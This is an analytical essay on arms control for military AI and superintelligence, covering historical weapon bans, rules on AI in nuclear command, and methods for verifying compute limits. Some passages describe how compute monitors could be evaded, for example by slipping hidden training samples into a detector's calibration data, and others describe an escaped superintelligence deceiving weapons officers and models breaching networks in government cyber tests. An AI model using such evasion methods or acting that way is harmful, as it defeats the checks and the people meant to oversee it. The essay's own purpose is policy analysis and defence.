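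Japan largely gave up firearms, an effective weapon, for 250 years. After 1603 its new rulers moved the gunsmiths to a single city, became almost their only customer and paid them whether or not they made guns. Control over a few suppliers made this policy possible, but it lasted because Japan had no strong enemy abroad and few at home. Henry VIII of England restricted gun ownership in 1523 but reversed the policy 20 years later, when he went to war with France. The United States and China may be able to control the supply of AI chips, but they are rivals, so they lack the condition that made Japan's policy last.

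### A ban on all military AI, and a ban on some of it

Lamberth and Scharre conclude that a total ban on military AI is "unworkable", but that states could prohibit some applications if the rule were clear and each state could check that the others complied. "No AI" is much less clear than "no gas", because people disagree about what counts as AI and armies use it for routine work such as predicting when an engine will need repair. They compare a total ban to a promise by nineteenth-century states to fight without any industrial technology. Those states did ban some products of industry, such as bullets that explode inside the body.

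This is consistent with the finding that complete bans last longer than partial ones, because a complete ban can cover something narrow. The 1925 treaty banned poison gas from the battlefield in all circumstances but did not restrict the chemical industry. A similar rule for AI would forbid one application entirely. A rule that allowed AI targeting "with appropriate care" would be more like the partial limits on bombing cities.

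Lamberth and Scharre's conclusion does not settle whether states could ban ASI, which is a much narrower category than all military AI. A limit on large training runs would not affect engine-repair software, for example. Lamberth and Scharre are fairly hopeful about controlling advanced AI through chips. In 2023 the United States, Japan and the Netherlands supplied 90% of the market for chip-making equipment. But they recommend that Washington keep its control over the supply and restrict China's access. A treaty to halt ASI would need China's consent, and China would have no reason to regard a limit imposed on it by other states as a fair exchange.

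### How far the record can be trusted

Forty-four cases are few for so many factors, especially when several factors changed together. Between 1915 and 1939, gas became a less promising weapon, the rule against it became simpler, and the threat of retaliation became more credible. Counting cases cannot separate the effects of these three changes. Scharre's table also does not include scores for the factors in each case. Scharre and Lamberth judged the factors in the case histories, already knowing the outcomes, and it is easy to conclude that a weapon had little military value once armies have done without it.

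The finding that simple bans work best also has the problem that Downs and colleagues saw in records of compliance. States tend to accept simple bans on weapons they can spare, such as blinding lasers, and to insist on exceptions for weapons they need, such as submarines. The submarine rules might have failed even if they had been simpler. The success of a clearly worded ban on blinding lasers is therefore not a good reason to expect a similarly clear ban on ASI to hold.

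Some of the verdicts are also out of date, because the table was published in 2022, before New START expired and Ukraine suspended the mine ban.

Some early arms control rules failed but still helped later negotiators. The 1899 rule on gas weapons failed within 16 years, but the treaties of 1925 and 1993 built on it. Lamberth and Scharre count more than 15 arms control meetings among the leading powers between 1868 and 1938, with modest results. Negotiators could learn from failed rules because the world survived the failures, and it is less certain that the world would survive the failure of a rule on ASI.

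None of the 44 cases concerned a weapon that might turn on its owner by pursuing its own goals. The closest parallel is a gas accident at the Battle of Loos in 1915, when British troops released chlorine in a poor wind and the cloud drifted back into their own trenches, while the Germans were largely unharmed. Britain kept using gas but switched to artillery shells, which burst at a safer distance. A government whose ASI misbehaved might likewise treat the problem as one for its engineers. An accident would help a treaty only if it convinced leaders that their engineers could not fix the problem.

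## Regulating uses when the capability is already widespread

Rivals who will not give up a technology may still agree to limit how they use it. The argument for taking this approach to military AI is that many states and companies already have capable AI, and much of their use is civilian. They would therefore lose far more by giving it up than by giving up a weapon, and they will refuse. If a treaty required them to give it up, a dishonest government could keep its models on ordinary office computers, where inspectors would probably miss them, and only honest governments would disarm. The remaining option is to regulate use. For example, a government could keep all its software but promise never to let a machine launch its nuclear weapons.

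The history of arms control gives this some support. The treaties of 1868 to 1936 restricted particular weapons, or how armies used them. As Lamberth and Scharre note, none was meant to stop the spread of chemistry or the internal combustion engine. An 1899 treaty banned the use of expanding bullets in war, but police forces now use them widely because they are less likely to pass through a target and hit a bystander.

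Most governments also have more influence over how AI is used than over how it is developed. Only a few countries produce the most advanced AI, but the others can regulate how organisations on their own territory use it. That advantage mostly disappears in war, when a state uses its weapons on another's territory. *Global, selective, or both?* concludes that limits on military AI work only if all the major military powers accept them. Rules on use don't remove that difficulty, but they require those powers to give up less.

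### How far the capabilities have spread

The evidence that many states have the capability is strongest for targeting. American forces used Maven to choose targets in Iran, NATO has bought the same system, and Israel used Lavender in Gaza. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2025) described countries using AI to identify targets "from Ukraine to Gaza". In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a joint article by American and Chinese experts, Sisson writes that both countries' armed forces are building AI into their platforms.

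Open-weight models give states abilities that they could not develop by training such models themselves. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers set during training, anyone can download the model, run it and retrain it. Lamberth and Scharre found that open equivalents of two leading systems of the early 2020s, the language model GPT-3 and the image generator DALL·E, appeared 14 and 15 months after the originals. Meta tried to restrict access to its model LLaMA, but someone leaked it on the website 4chan. As of 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese and are some months behind the leading closed models.

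AI's ability to break into computer networks is newer and less widespread. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then built harder simulations, and its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into the hardest one in every run they completed. That network had stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their defences at once.

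The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was actively defending the network, and a set-up mistake gave the models extra access at the start. Because one company made both models, the test is also better evidence of how fast the ability is growing than of how far it has spread. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 provided a little more evidence of spread earlier in the year, when it became the second model to complete one of the institute's multi-step attacks. The institute took this as a sign that the gains were not limited to one model family, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

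However, a capability held by two American companies is not yet widespread among states. *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's declaration on AI and nuclear weapons, describes the most advanced AI as increasingly concentrated in a few countries and corporations. The argument for regulating uses therefore fits the AI of a year or two ago better than the newest models. But treaties take years to negotiate, and if open developers keep catching up, the hacking ability that only a few companies have today will be common by the time a treaty enters into force.

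### Whether the argument applies to superintelligence

As far as anyone knows, nobody has an ASI, so no army depends on one and no government would have to give one up. Lamberth and Scharre observe that a weapon may be easier to ban before militaries rely on it. Their examples of successful early bans include those on nuclear weapons on the seabed and military bases on the moon. If the reason to give up on banning a capability is that it is already widespread, then states have reason to try banning ASI soon, while nobody has it.

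This conclusion needs two qualifications. Governments and companies want ASI much more than anyone wanted a military base on the moon. A ban on ASI would also stop work that is already under way, because several companies are now carrying out the large training runs and research that lead towards it.

The opportunity would also end quickly once somebody built a superintelligence. Running a trained model takes much less computing power than training it, and a thief could steal a copy. States would then face widespread possession of something far more dangerous than a targeting program.

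### Forbidden uses and permitted uses

A list of forbidden uses and a list of permitted uses can have the same effect on uses that the negotiators thought of. But AI will produce many uses that nobody thought of, which a list of forbidden uses leaves legal and a list of permitted uses forbids or restricts.

Armed forces will usually prefer a list of forbidden uses, because they remain free to do anything the list leaves out. Sun Chenghao, a Chinese contributor to Sisson's article, recommends "red lines", meaning categories of military AI that are strictly off limits. Sun also wants the required degree of human control to depend on the task. In nuclear command and in identifying targets for lethal attacks, a person would have to approve the system's actions, or at least supervise it and be able to step in. Supply systems and some surveillance systems could gradually become autonomous.

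### How the chemical weapons treaty handles dual use

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is the best existing model of a permitted-use list. Its negotiators could not ban poisonous chemicals, because industry depends on them. Chlorine, which German troops released at Ypres, also disinfects drinking water. Under the definition published by the OPCW, the agency that oversees the treaty, a toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for an allowed purpose and holds a type and quantity that fit that purpose. The treaty allows four kinds of purpose:

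- peaceful work, such as industry, farming, research and medicine;
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons;
- military work that does not use poison as a method of warfare;
- law enforcement, including riot control.

This rule is called the general purpose criterion. The OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains that the treaty lists the purposes it allows but never defines a chemical weapons purpose. The treaty uses a simpler test for munitions, based on their design. A shell or spray tank specifically designed to harm people with toxic chemicals is a chemical weapon, regardless of quantity.

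The criterion closes the loophole Germany used at Ypres, because the method of release no longer matters. The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* discusses chlorine in connection with an attack on the Syrian town of Douma. Chlorine becomes a chemical weapon when somebody releases it to harm people, and the same test covers chemicals not yet invented.

Lists of substances handle new chemicals less well. The convention's three lists, called schedules, tell governments and inspectors which chemicals to watch most closely. Soviet chemists designed the Novichok nerve agents partly to get round the controls of their time, according to *The Blurred Lines Between New Psychoactive Substances and Potential Chemical Weapons* (Valenzuela-Tapia, Quintul and colleagues, 2025). Makers of recreational drugs keep altering their molecules for a similar reason, and the UN's drugs office has counted more than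 1,200 new drugs in ten years. Under the general purpose criterion, using a newly invented poison in war would still be illegal even if it were on no list.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's weak point is the purposes it allows. One of them is law enforcement, so a government can try to justify using a chemical at home that it could not lawfully use in battle. In 2002, Chechen fighters took about 800 people hostage in a Moscow theatre, and the Russian government used a gas based on relatives of fentanyl, a strong painkiller, to end the siege. Valenzuela-Tapia and colleagues put the dead at 33 hostage-takers and 123 hostages.

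For AI, a similar rule might forbid armed forces to use general-purpose models except for named tasks. It would be hard to find an equivalent to the test of type and quantity, because one copy of a model can serve any purpose. Inspectors could perhaps check what data the model receives and what equipment it can control. A model that plans fuel deliveries, for example, does not need a connection to a missile battery.

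### Two tiers for autonomous weapons

The two-tier approach to autonomous weapons also combines a ban on some weapons with limits on the use of others. It is not a permitted-use list, because any weapon outside the banned tier would stay legal as long as its users respected the limits. The ban might add little, because it covers weapons that nobody can use without violating the laws of war, so using them is already illegal. It would mainly stop states from building and buying these weapons, and perhaps settle which weapons belong in the banned tier.

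Much of the argument is therefore about where the tiers begin and end. Bruun and colleagues report that at the 2025 Geneva talks, India, Japan and Singapore wanted the rules to cover only systems that identify, select and engage targets. They feared that leaving out "identify" would extend the rules to guided missiles. New Zealand, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and most others replied that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that the extra word could make the rules too narrow.

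The United States, Russia, China and Israel wanted to keep the word "lethal". Most states wanted to delete it, and some warned that keeping it might exclude weapons that only injure people or damage property. Bruun and colleagues think these technical disputes reflect each state's interest in how much the rules will cover.

The limits in the second tier depend on the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment". Most states accepted it in 2025, partly because it leaves the amount of control open. India and Israel had reservations, including about whether it would apply at every stage from design to use. The United States called such control useful guidance but denied that existing law requires it, while Austria, Pakistan and the Red Cross said the law already implies it. States could adopt the phrase and still disagree about whether a particular weapon complied.

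### Three drafts of a rule on nuclear command

The effect of a rule on AI in nuclear command would depend heavily on its wording. A nuclear command system consists of the sensors, computers, communication links and people that detect an attack, present options to a leader and transmit orders. In March 2026, the commander of the organisation that runs American nuclear forces told Congress that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission (Kimball, 2026, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*).

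Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, worries that AI will speed up decisions until people can no longer check them properly. A president might have minutes to choose from a list of targets that algorithms had drawn up. People under stress also tend to trust a computer's advice over their own judgement, which is known as automation bias.

Negotiators could respond with any of these rules:

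1. **Capability ban.** No party may have AI in any system that it uses for nuclear command, control or communications.
2. **Forbidden use.** No party may let an automated system make the final decision to launch a nuclear weapon.
3. **Permitted-use list.** A party may use AI in nuclear command only to predict equipment failures, to detect intruders in its networks, and to sort warning data for human analysts on computers with no physical link to launch systems.

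The wording is illustrative. The forbidden use closely follows the Nobel laureates' declaration, and physically separating warning from launch is one of Kimball's proposals.

| | Capability ban | Forbidden use | Permitted-use list |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stays legal | Only systems without AI | Everything short of the final decision, including AI that picks targets and recommends a strike | The three named tasks |
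| What an inspector looks for | Any AI, anywhere in the system | A step before launch that only a person can carry out | AI doing any other task, and any link from warning to launch |
| What happens when someone invents a new technique | The parties argue about whether it counts as AI | It is legal unless it makes the final decision | It is illegal unless the parties add it, or it fits a named task |

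The capability ban would require states to remove tools they already use and open their most secret networks to a search for any trace of AI. Although it looks like the safest option, it might make those networks less safe, because an attacker could use a model like GPT-6.2 Astra to look for a way in while the defenders could not use AI to find the intruder.

A ban on this use is much easier to accept, but it may restrict too little. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a warning system raises one false alarm every ten years, and that officials who see it have a 1% chance of believing it and launching. A mistaken launch would then happen about once in 1,000 years. If AI gives them less time to think and a more convincing picture of an attack, the chance might rise to 20%, or about one mistaken launch every 50 years. Both cases comply with the rule because a person makes the final decision.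 This is why Kimball calls having a human in the loop necessary but insufficient.

A permitted-use list covers more of the path to a launch. AI could not choose targets or suggest a response, because neither task is on the list. Its weakness is that words such as "sort" can be interpreted broadly. A program that puts the most alarming reports at the top of an analyst's screen is sorting data, but it also influences what a president will hear. The parties would have to agree on technical annexes and revise them often.

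Negotiators could also lengthen the list of forbidden uses. Kimball would forbid AI from selecting targets for nuclear war plans, or choosing new targets once a nuclear war had begun. Each addition covers a known danger, but anything not on the list stays legal. Existing texts differ in scope. A UN General Assembly resolution of December 2025 urges nuclear-armed states to declare that their command systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on using nuclear weapons. This wording could cover more than a rule about the final decision, since a machine that raises an alarm and recommends a strike has arguably initiated the decision.

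### The Nobel laureates' call for a treaty

Clarke (2026) reports in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* that more than 200 people, including Nobel laureates, nuclear experts, religious leaders and AI specialists from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, discussed the subject for three days in July 2026 at the Pope's summer residence. Over a dozen laureates signed the resulting declaration in Rome on 16 July, according to Diaz-Maurin (2026) in *AI for peace*.

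The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly called for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into the systems that command and launch nuclear weapons, to preserve "meaningful human control". The final decision to launch should never belong to an automated system. The participants also asked nuclear-armed states to check whether an AI could manipulate their forces, and to prevent malicious uses of AI in cyber operations against nuclear infrastructure.

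The rule on the final decision is clear enough to put in a treaty, but the rule on reckless integration is not, because every nuclear-armed state will describe its own integration as careful. Pugwash's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* (2026) records that the participants kept returning to one part of this problem, the difficulty of defining meaningful human control when AI also affects the information people rely on. Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, whom Clarke quotes, called the declaration a useful starting point whose practical value depends on whether governments turn its principles into rules.

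Besides rules on use, the laureates proposed a condition on development. They said that no government should permit fully automated recursive self-improvement unless people can monitor it and, if necessary, halt it. The condition would apply to company research laboratories as well as armies.

### Objections to rules on use

Other states may not discover that a government has broken a use rule until the harm is done. Satellites can photograph a missile silo, but Lamberth and Scharre point out that an adversary probably could not observe a limit on AI in nuclear command. Colin Kahl, an American contributor to Sisson's article, describes a "double-distinguishability problem": military software may sit on civilian networks, and a drone or satellite with AI looks much like one without it from the outside. The difficulty of finding banned software is therefore as much a problem for use rules as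 for capability bans, although it was supposed to be a reason for choosing use rules.

Negotiators can sometimes base a rule on something visible. Lamberth and Scharre suggest that states that feared swarms of small drones hunting people could ban all armed small drones, whatever software they ran. Cold War treaties similarly limited whole classes of missiles, not only those with nuclear warheads. Such a rule is really a narrow capability ban, and it deprives armies of some weapons that nobody objected to.

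Governments also have little to gain from secretly letting a machine start a nuclear war. But a government that expects an enemy's first strike to kill its leaders might want an automatic response.

A software update can also change what a system does within minutes. An army could show inspectors a program that only sorts warning data and install another after they left. Lamberth and Scharre consider devices that would monitor the software continuously, but they warn that an innocent update on the eve of a war could look like cheating. A physical gap between warning computers and launch systems is harder to get around, because somebody would have to install equipment to bridge it. Few other uses of AI have an obvious place for such a gap. An analyst's computer, for example, needs a connection to its data, and that connection can serve both lawful and unlawful tasks.

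Opponents of nuclear weapons may dislike a permitted-use list for a different reason, since listing AI-assisted warning as lawful would give it official approval. The Moscow siege shows that an exception can protect conduct that many people find appalling. Sun raises a related concern that human control in many systems is only formal approval, with little real chance to intervene. If a treaty accepted such approval as human control, governments could describe a mostly automatic decision as a human one.

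These are good reasons to keep a permitted list short and give each entry an expiry date. They are weaker reasons to prefer a list of forbidden uses, which leaves far more uses legal because it permits anything it omits. The armed forces are also adopting these tools without a treaty.

Rules on how weapons may be used have held up poorly in war when they depended on circumstances, as the rules on submarines and bombing did. A ban on automated launch would avoid much of this problem because it has no exceptions, but a requirement for "context-appropriate" control over weapons in battle would still depend on circumstances.

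The hardest objection to answer is that rules on use would not bind an ASI that escapes control. They apply to the people who decide what a machine is for, and an escaped ASI would decide that itself. Supporters can reply that the rules would still limit what it could seize. If no AI were connected to nuclear launch systems, an ASI would have to get in from outside. This would give some protection, but the British test showed that current models can already find routes into a network that its designers did not plant. An ASI might also deceive the officers who control the weapons, or cause a catastrophe without nuclear weapons.

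### Which design suits which danger

Rules on how AI may be used are most useful for preventing people from starting a war by acting too quickly on bad advice from present-day AI, a danger that doesn't depend on ASI. A list of permitted AI uses in nuclear command would address this danger directly. A ban on automated launch would address part of it, and governments could agree on one sooner.

Rules on use do much less to avert a preventive strike. A government that fears a rival's ASI fears what the rival could do with it, and a use rule still lets the rival build it. Kahl proposes that the United States and China promise not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command systems. That promise might calm a government that feared losing its ability to retaliate, but only while it believed the promise. A permitted-use list with declared systems would reassure both sides slightly more,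 since each would know what the other claimed to be doing. A capability ban would reassure them most, if each could check that the other was complying.

Use rules fit ASI-enabled war more exactly than they fit other dangers, because a state decides to use the system for an attack. A treaty could forbid that use in one sentence. But the state would already have the ASI, and it would be tempted to break the rule when it expected to win quickly. A list of permitted uses would make preparing for such a war illegal earlier, while the army was connecting the system to its weapons and training it for the campaign. Other states might then have time to respond if they found out.

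Only a capability ban addresses the source of an ASI-directed war. Rules on permitted and forbidden uses can keep some weapons out of an ASI's reach, and should do the same for much weaker AI, but they cannot stop a company from building an ASI for a lawful civilian purpose and then losing control of it.

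## Verifying limits on military AI

A ban on building ASI and a rule on using military AI both depend on whether governments can check what their rivals are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides this work into confirming that known data centres are doing what their owners declare and confirming that nobody has hidden other data centres or scattered collections of chips. Inspectors could look for evidence at seven points between the chip factory and the battlefield.

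| Point | What an inspector would measure | Secrets the check exposes | How a state could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip factories | Output, construction, electricity use | Manufacturing methods | Under-report output |
| Chip shipments | Serial numbers, location of each chip | Who buys chips, including the armed forces | Smuggle chips through third countries |
| Data centres | Number of chips, power, heat | Layout, security, customers | Spread chips over small sites |
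| Training runs | Operations performed, current drawn, saved copies of the model | Training data and methods | Mix training with permitted work |
| Finished models | A digital fingerprint, answers to tests | The model itself and its weaknesses | Keep another copy, or retrain after the test |
| Weapons | Size, payload, behaviour in trials, software | Design and vulnerabilities | Install different software later |
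| Orders in battle | Who approved an attack, and how quickly | Targets, intelligence sources, tactics | Falsify records, or approve everything |

### Counting and finding chips

Chip factories are a good place to start verification because there are few of them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 ways to monitor or control AI hardware, cites a 2023 count of fewer than two dozen plants making advanced chips. Satellites can photograph new plants under construction. The chip register in Scher and colleagues' draft could then track each chip, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium.

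A register does not prove where a chip is now, but a timing test could help. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question that can be answered only with the chip's secret key, and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the reply must come from within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away but cannot make it seem nearer, unless somebody has copied the key into another device. Ansari cites an estimate that the system would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years.

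Chips sold before a treaty are harder to find. Scher and colleagues would combine sales records, mandatory reports, intelligence, electricity data, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) recommend tracking chips because they expect secret data centres to be difficult to detect. Smaller sites are harder to detect. Infrared cameras can pick up the heat from a hall containing thousands of chips, but 16 H100s, at about 700 watts each, draw only about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a fast home charger for an electric car. Owners may also be able to spread one training run over many sites. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on machines on different continents, connected at ordinary internet speeds.

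### Checking what the chips are doing

Power measurements on individual chips are more informative than a data centre's electricity bill, which will not show whether it is training an AI or simulating the climate. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe around a power cable of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded about 23 hours of activity. Kimpson built a monitor by fitting a statistical model to recordings of the declared work (running an existing AI model or sitting idle) and set the monitor to flag anything different. On the test day, the chip switched between declared work and hidden training. The monitor caught all 188 scored episodes of training, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in almost nine hours of declared work.

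The probe records only current, so it reveals little about the model or its users. But the method depends on an honest recording of the declared work. When Kimpson mixed 18 five-second samples of training into the 340 samples that set the alarm threshold, the monitor missed the best-hidden training entirely and gave no sign that anything was wrong. The experiment also used a single chip and a model about 4,000 times smaller than DeepSeek-V3, and Kimpson did not adapt the disguises to the detector.

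Two other studies from 2026, which Kimpson summarises, gave their detectors labelled examples of training. The detectors identified training with 97% and 98% accuracy in ordinary conditions. Against one kind of disguise, detection fell to 43% in one study and to between 48% and 88% in the other, where a second test raised it to at least 98%.

Inspectors could also check a declared training run by repeating parts of it. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals, with a record of the data used between them. The inspector picks intervals at random, repeats the calculations and compares the results. If the developer falsified a fraction f of the intervals, the chance that n random checks catch at least one is

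1 − (1 − f)^n.

If a developer falsifies 1% of the steps in its record of a training run, an inspector who checks 300 steps at random has a 95% chance of catching at least one false one. This takes far less computation than repeating the whole run, but the inspector needs the developer's data and methods, which a company or an army wants to hide.

Researchers are trying to get round this with privacy-preserving checks. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system for customers who pay a company to adapt its secret model. The company records intermediate results and gives the customer their hashes, short codes that would no longer match if anyone altered the records. The customer can later choose which parts of the model and which training steps to check. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a system that uses a secure enclave, a part of a processor designed to be unreadable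 even to the machine's owner. The enclave repeats a sample of the training steps, stops the run if the results differ too much, and otherwise issues a certificate at the end.

Rival governments may not trust each other's enclaves. Researchers have repeatedly broken into Intel's, and Ansari notes that the version on Nvidia's chips did not yet work across the many chips a large run would require. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record fingerprints of all the data entering and leaving a cluster without relying on a processor that both sides trust. The method is not designed to find undeclared computers.

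According to Ansari, on-site inspection is usable now and chip registers need only engineering work. Secure on-chip operation counters, proofs of training and hardware off-switches, which a treaty would need most, still require research. Chips such as the H100 already count their operations, but Nvidia built the counters for debugging, and an owner could tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that developing a secure version would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had it.

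Because each method has gaps, Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, including functions built into chips, taps on the network between them, and sensors like Kimpson's. As an example with invented numbers, if three independent checks each missed a violation 30% of the time, all three would miss it less than 3% of the time. Layering helps less if one trick can defeat several layers. Scher and Thiergart also warn that it may be very difficult to secure verification against a highly capable AI that is helping the violator.

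### Models, weapons and orders

A digital fingerprint can show that a model is the same file that inspectors examined earlier, but not how many other copies exist. Testing the model shows some of what it can do. Researchers also try to read a model's internal workings, but Fujimoto and Benz say these methods cannot yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept as conclusive.

For weapons, Lamberth and Scharre suggest intrusive inspections, limits on features that outsiders can see, such as size and payload, or limits on computing hardware. An inspector who read a drone's software to learn whether it could attack without approval might also learn how to jam or deceive it. Checking a limit on the drone's processor would reveal less, but the limit would become less restrictive as methods improved, as would a limit on training.

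No army will let enemy inspectors into its headquarters during a battle. A treaty could instead require each army to record what its AI recommended, who approved the attack and how long that person took. The army could publish hashes of the records at the time. After the war, it could open the records to an investigator, who could detect any later tampering by checking them against the hashes. The hashes would not reveal an officer who waited 30 seconds and then approved everything, or an attack that nobody recorded.

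### Why a large training run is easier to check than a use

The difference in scale is enormous. A language model needs roughly two operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of one) that it writes. A model with 100 billion parameters that writes a 1,000-token recommendation on which target to strike therefore uses about

2 × 10^11 × 10^3 = 2 × 10^14 FLOP.

One H100 can do that in about half a second. A training run at the top limit in Scher and colleagues' draft uses five billion times as much computation. Even if the model reasoned for 100 times as long before answering, the training run would still use 50 million times as much. Inspectors have weeks to notice a training run on a thousand chips, but the use they most want to prevent could finish before anyone checked.

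Under a limit on all large runs, inspectors also would not have to judge what the work is for, as they would under a rule that restricts only certain uses. Kimpson's probe distinguished training from running a model, but the experiment offered no way to tell whether the model was planning a fuel delivery or an air strike.

### Inspections that help the enemy

A state may refuse inspections even when it is not cheating, so better sensors would not remove every obstacle. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that inspections good enough to catch cheating often also reveal information that would help the inspecting side in a war. If they reveal too much, no deal is possible, even when both sides would be better off with fewer weapons.

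Iraq is their most striking case. By 1996 Saddam Hussein had suspended his nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes, but he kept obstructing UN inspectors. The office that had hidden the programmes also ran his personal security, and his palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work. Inspecting the office or the palaces could have helped someone kill or overthrow him. The United States was secretly encouraging such attempts, and the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams. American officials took his resistance as a sign that he still had weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

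Coe and Vaynman's mathematical model makes the problem more precise. Suppose one state might arm in secret while another monitors it. Let λ be the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, τ the chance that the monitor detects an effort that has not yet succeeded, G the gain from success, k the cost of trying and S the most that the state could lose if the deal collapsed. Leaving out the discounting of future benefits, the state will comply if

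[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k.

The left side is the expected loss from cheating, and the right side is the expected net gain. With the invented values λ = 0.1, S = 10, k = 1 and G = 40, the monitor needs at least a 22% chance of detection in each period. If G rises to 60, it needs at least 44%. This sets the minimum amount of monitoring, but there is also a maximum, beyond which the monitoring state learns so much that it would rather attack or arm than keep the deal. An agreement is possible only if the minimum is below the maximum.

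Limits on military AI need more monitoring because an ASI might be a very large prize, which raises G, and because a state could quickly turn a civilian model to military work, which raises λ. The most monitoring that states would accept could also be low. A complete register of AI chips would show a rival which buildings to bomb or sabotage, so a state that feared a preventive strike would have good reason to keep it incomplete.

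Coe and Vaynman also compare producing the material for nuclear bombs with building the bombs. The material is made slowly in a few large plants, while bombs can be built quickly in small operations that are easy to disguise on a military base. Inspectors can therefore check the production of material with less access to other secrets. Large AI training runs resemble producing the material, and military uses of AI resemble building the bombs.

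The theory may be too optimistic about AI in assuming that inspectors with enough access could detect any cheating. That is reasonable for missiles, but even an inspector with complete access to a general-purpose model could not know what its owner will later ask it to do.

The historical evidence also has limits. Coe and Vaynman say that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. That figure includes all the arming in those races, so it doesn't measure how much was caused by fear of inspections. In the 1930s, for example, Britain opposed inspections partly because they would reveal how few military supplies it had, but the great powers had many other reasons to arm.

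A neutral inspector could ease the problem by reporting only whether a state had complied. Both sides would have to trust that the inspector was honest and that no spies had joined the inspections, which is harder since US intelligence used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to spy. Remote sensors such as Kimpson's probe are an attractive alternative for this reason.

### The "dead zone" for arms control

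A second theory, from *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023), is based on how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military versions from its civilian ones, and how widely armies and the economy use it. Inspectors need more access if the versions look alike, and that access exposes more secrets if the technology is widely used.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian versions look different** | Long-range missiles from about 1970: best prospects | Warships: limits possible, often without inspectors |
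| **They look alike** | Nuclear technology: limits possible with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, satellites: the "dead zone" |

States can agree to limit a technology even when its civilian and military uses look alike. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, but governments accept nuclear inspectors because the inspections reveal little about their tanks or aircraft. Satellites are harder to cover by treaty because their uses also look alike and inspecting them can reveal much more. The United States and the Soviet Union tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle in the ban. The Reagan administration concluded that inspections close enough to settle such questions would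 expose too much about other military and civilian systems.

Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone and expect "insurmountable" difficulties in controlling it. They did not test this prediction, because their data cover 24 weapons and weapon platforms and exclude technologies that only support these. The dead zone contains just five cases. One is biotechnology, where states agreed to the Biological Weapons Convention. Vaynman and Volpe count that treaty in favour of their theory because states could not verify compliance. Another is motor vehicles, which probably escaped a ban mainly for reasons other than the difficulty of inspections.

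This description fits the use of AI better than the training of the largest models. The software that helps a general choose targets may be nearly identical to software in an office, and inspecting it could expose military and commercial secrets. Large training runs are closer to the nuclear case because they need unusual concentrations of chips, though they are not quite as isolated as a reactor, since the same data centre may also serve banks, hospitals and intelligence agencies.

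When the military and civilian versions of a technology look alike, a treaty can also ban both. Coe and Vaynman observe that the great powers could have banned all motorised vehicles, civilian and military, between the wars. Violations would have been easy to spot, but the economic cost would have been absurd. Scher and colleagues propose a similar ban on large training runs, which would be easy to check partly because it would stop so much civilian work.

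Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states manage behaviour instead of limiting capabilities. Governments could then watch for harmful effects without inspecting each other's software. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that states could respond only after the damage was done, which may be tolerable for a cyberattack on a bank but not for an attack by an ASI.

### Two missiles that looked the same

The 1987 INF Treaty, which abolished American and Soviet land-based intermediate-range missiles, shows how a narrow measurement can settle a difficult case. It banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the longer-range SS-25, and Fujimoto and Benz describe the two as identical from the outside. The SS-20 carried three nuclear warheads and the SS-25 carried one, so the two missiles gave off neutrons in different patterns. Inspectors used a radiation detector to tell the patterns apart without opening the missile.

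In the early 1980s the United States first proposed inspections at any time and in any place, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive factories. In the second round of talks, from 1985, it proposed access to a single production site, with a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. Soviet leaders also changed their minds about inspections. According to Coe and Vaynman, they decided that their generals were mostly protecting waste and incompetence, not military strength. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues more generally that political change at home, such as a new leader, can lead adversaries to risk an agreement with intensive verification.

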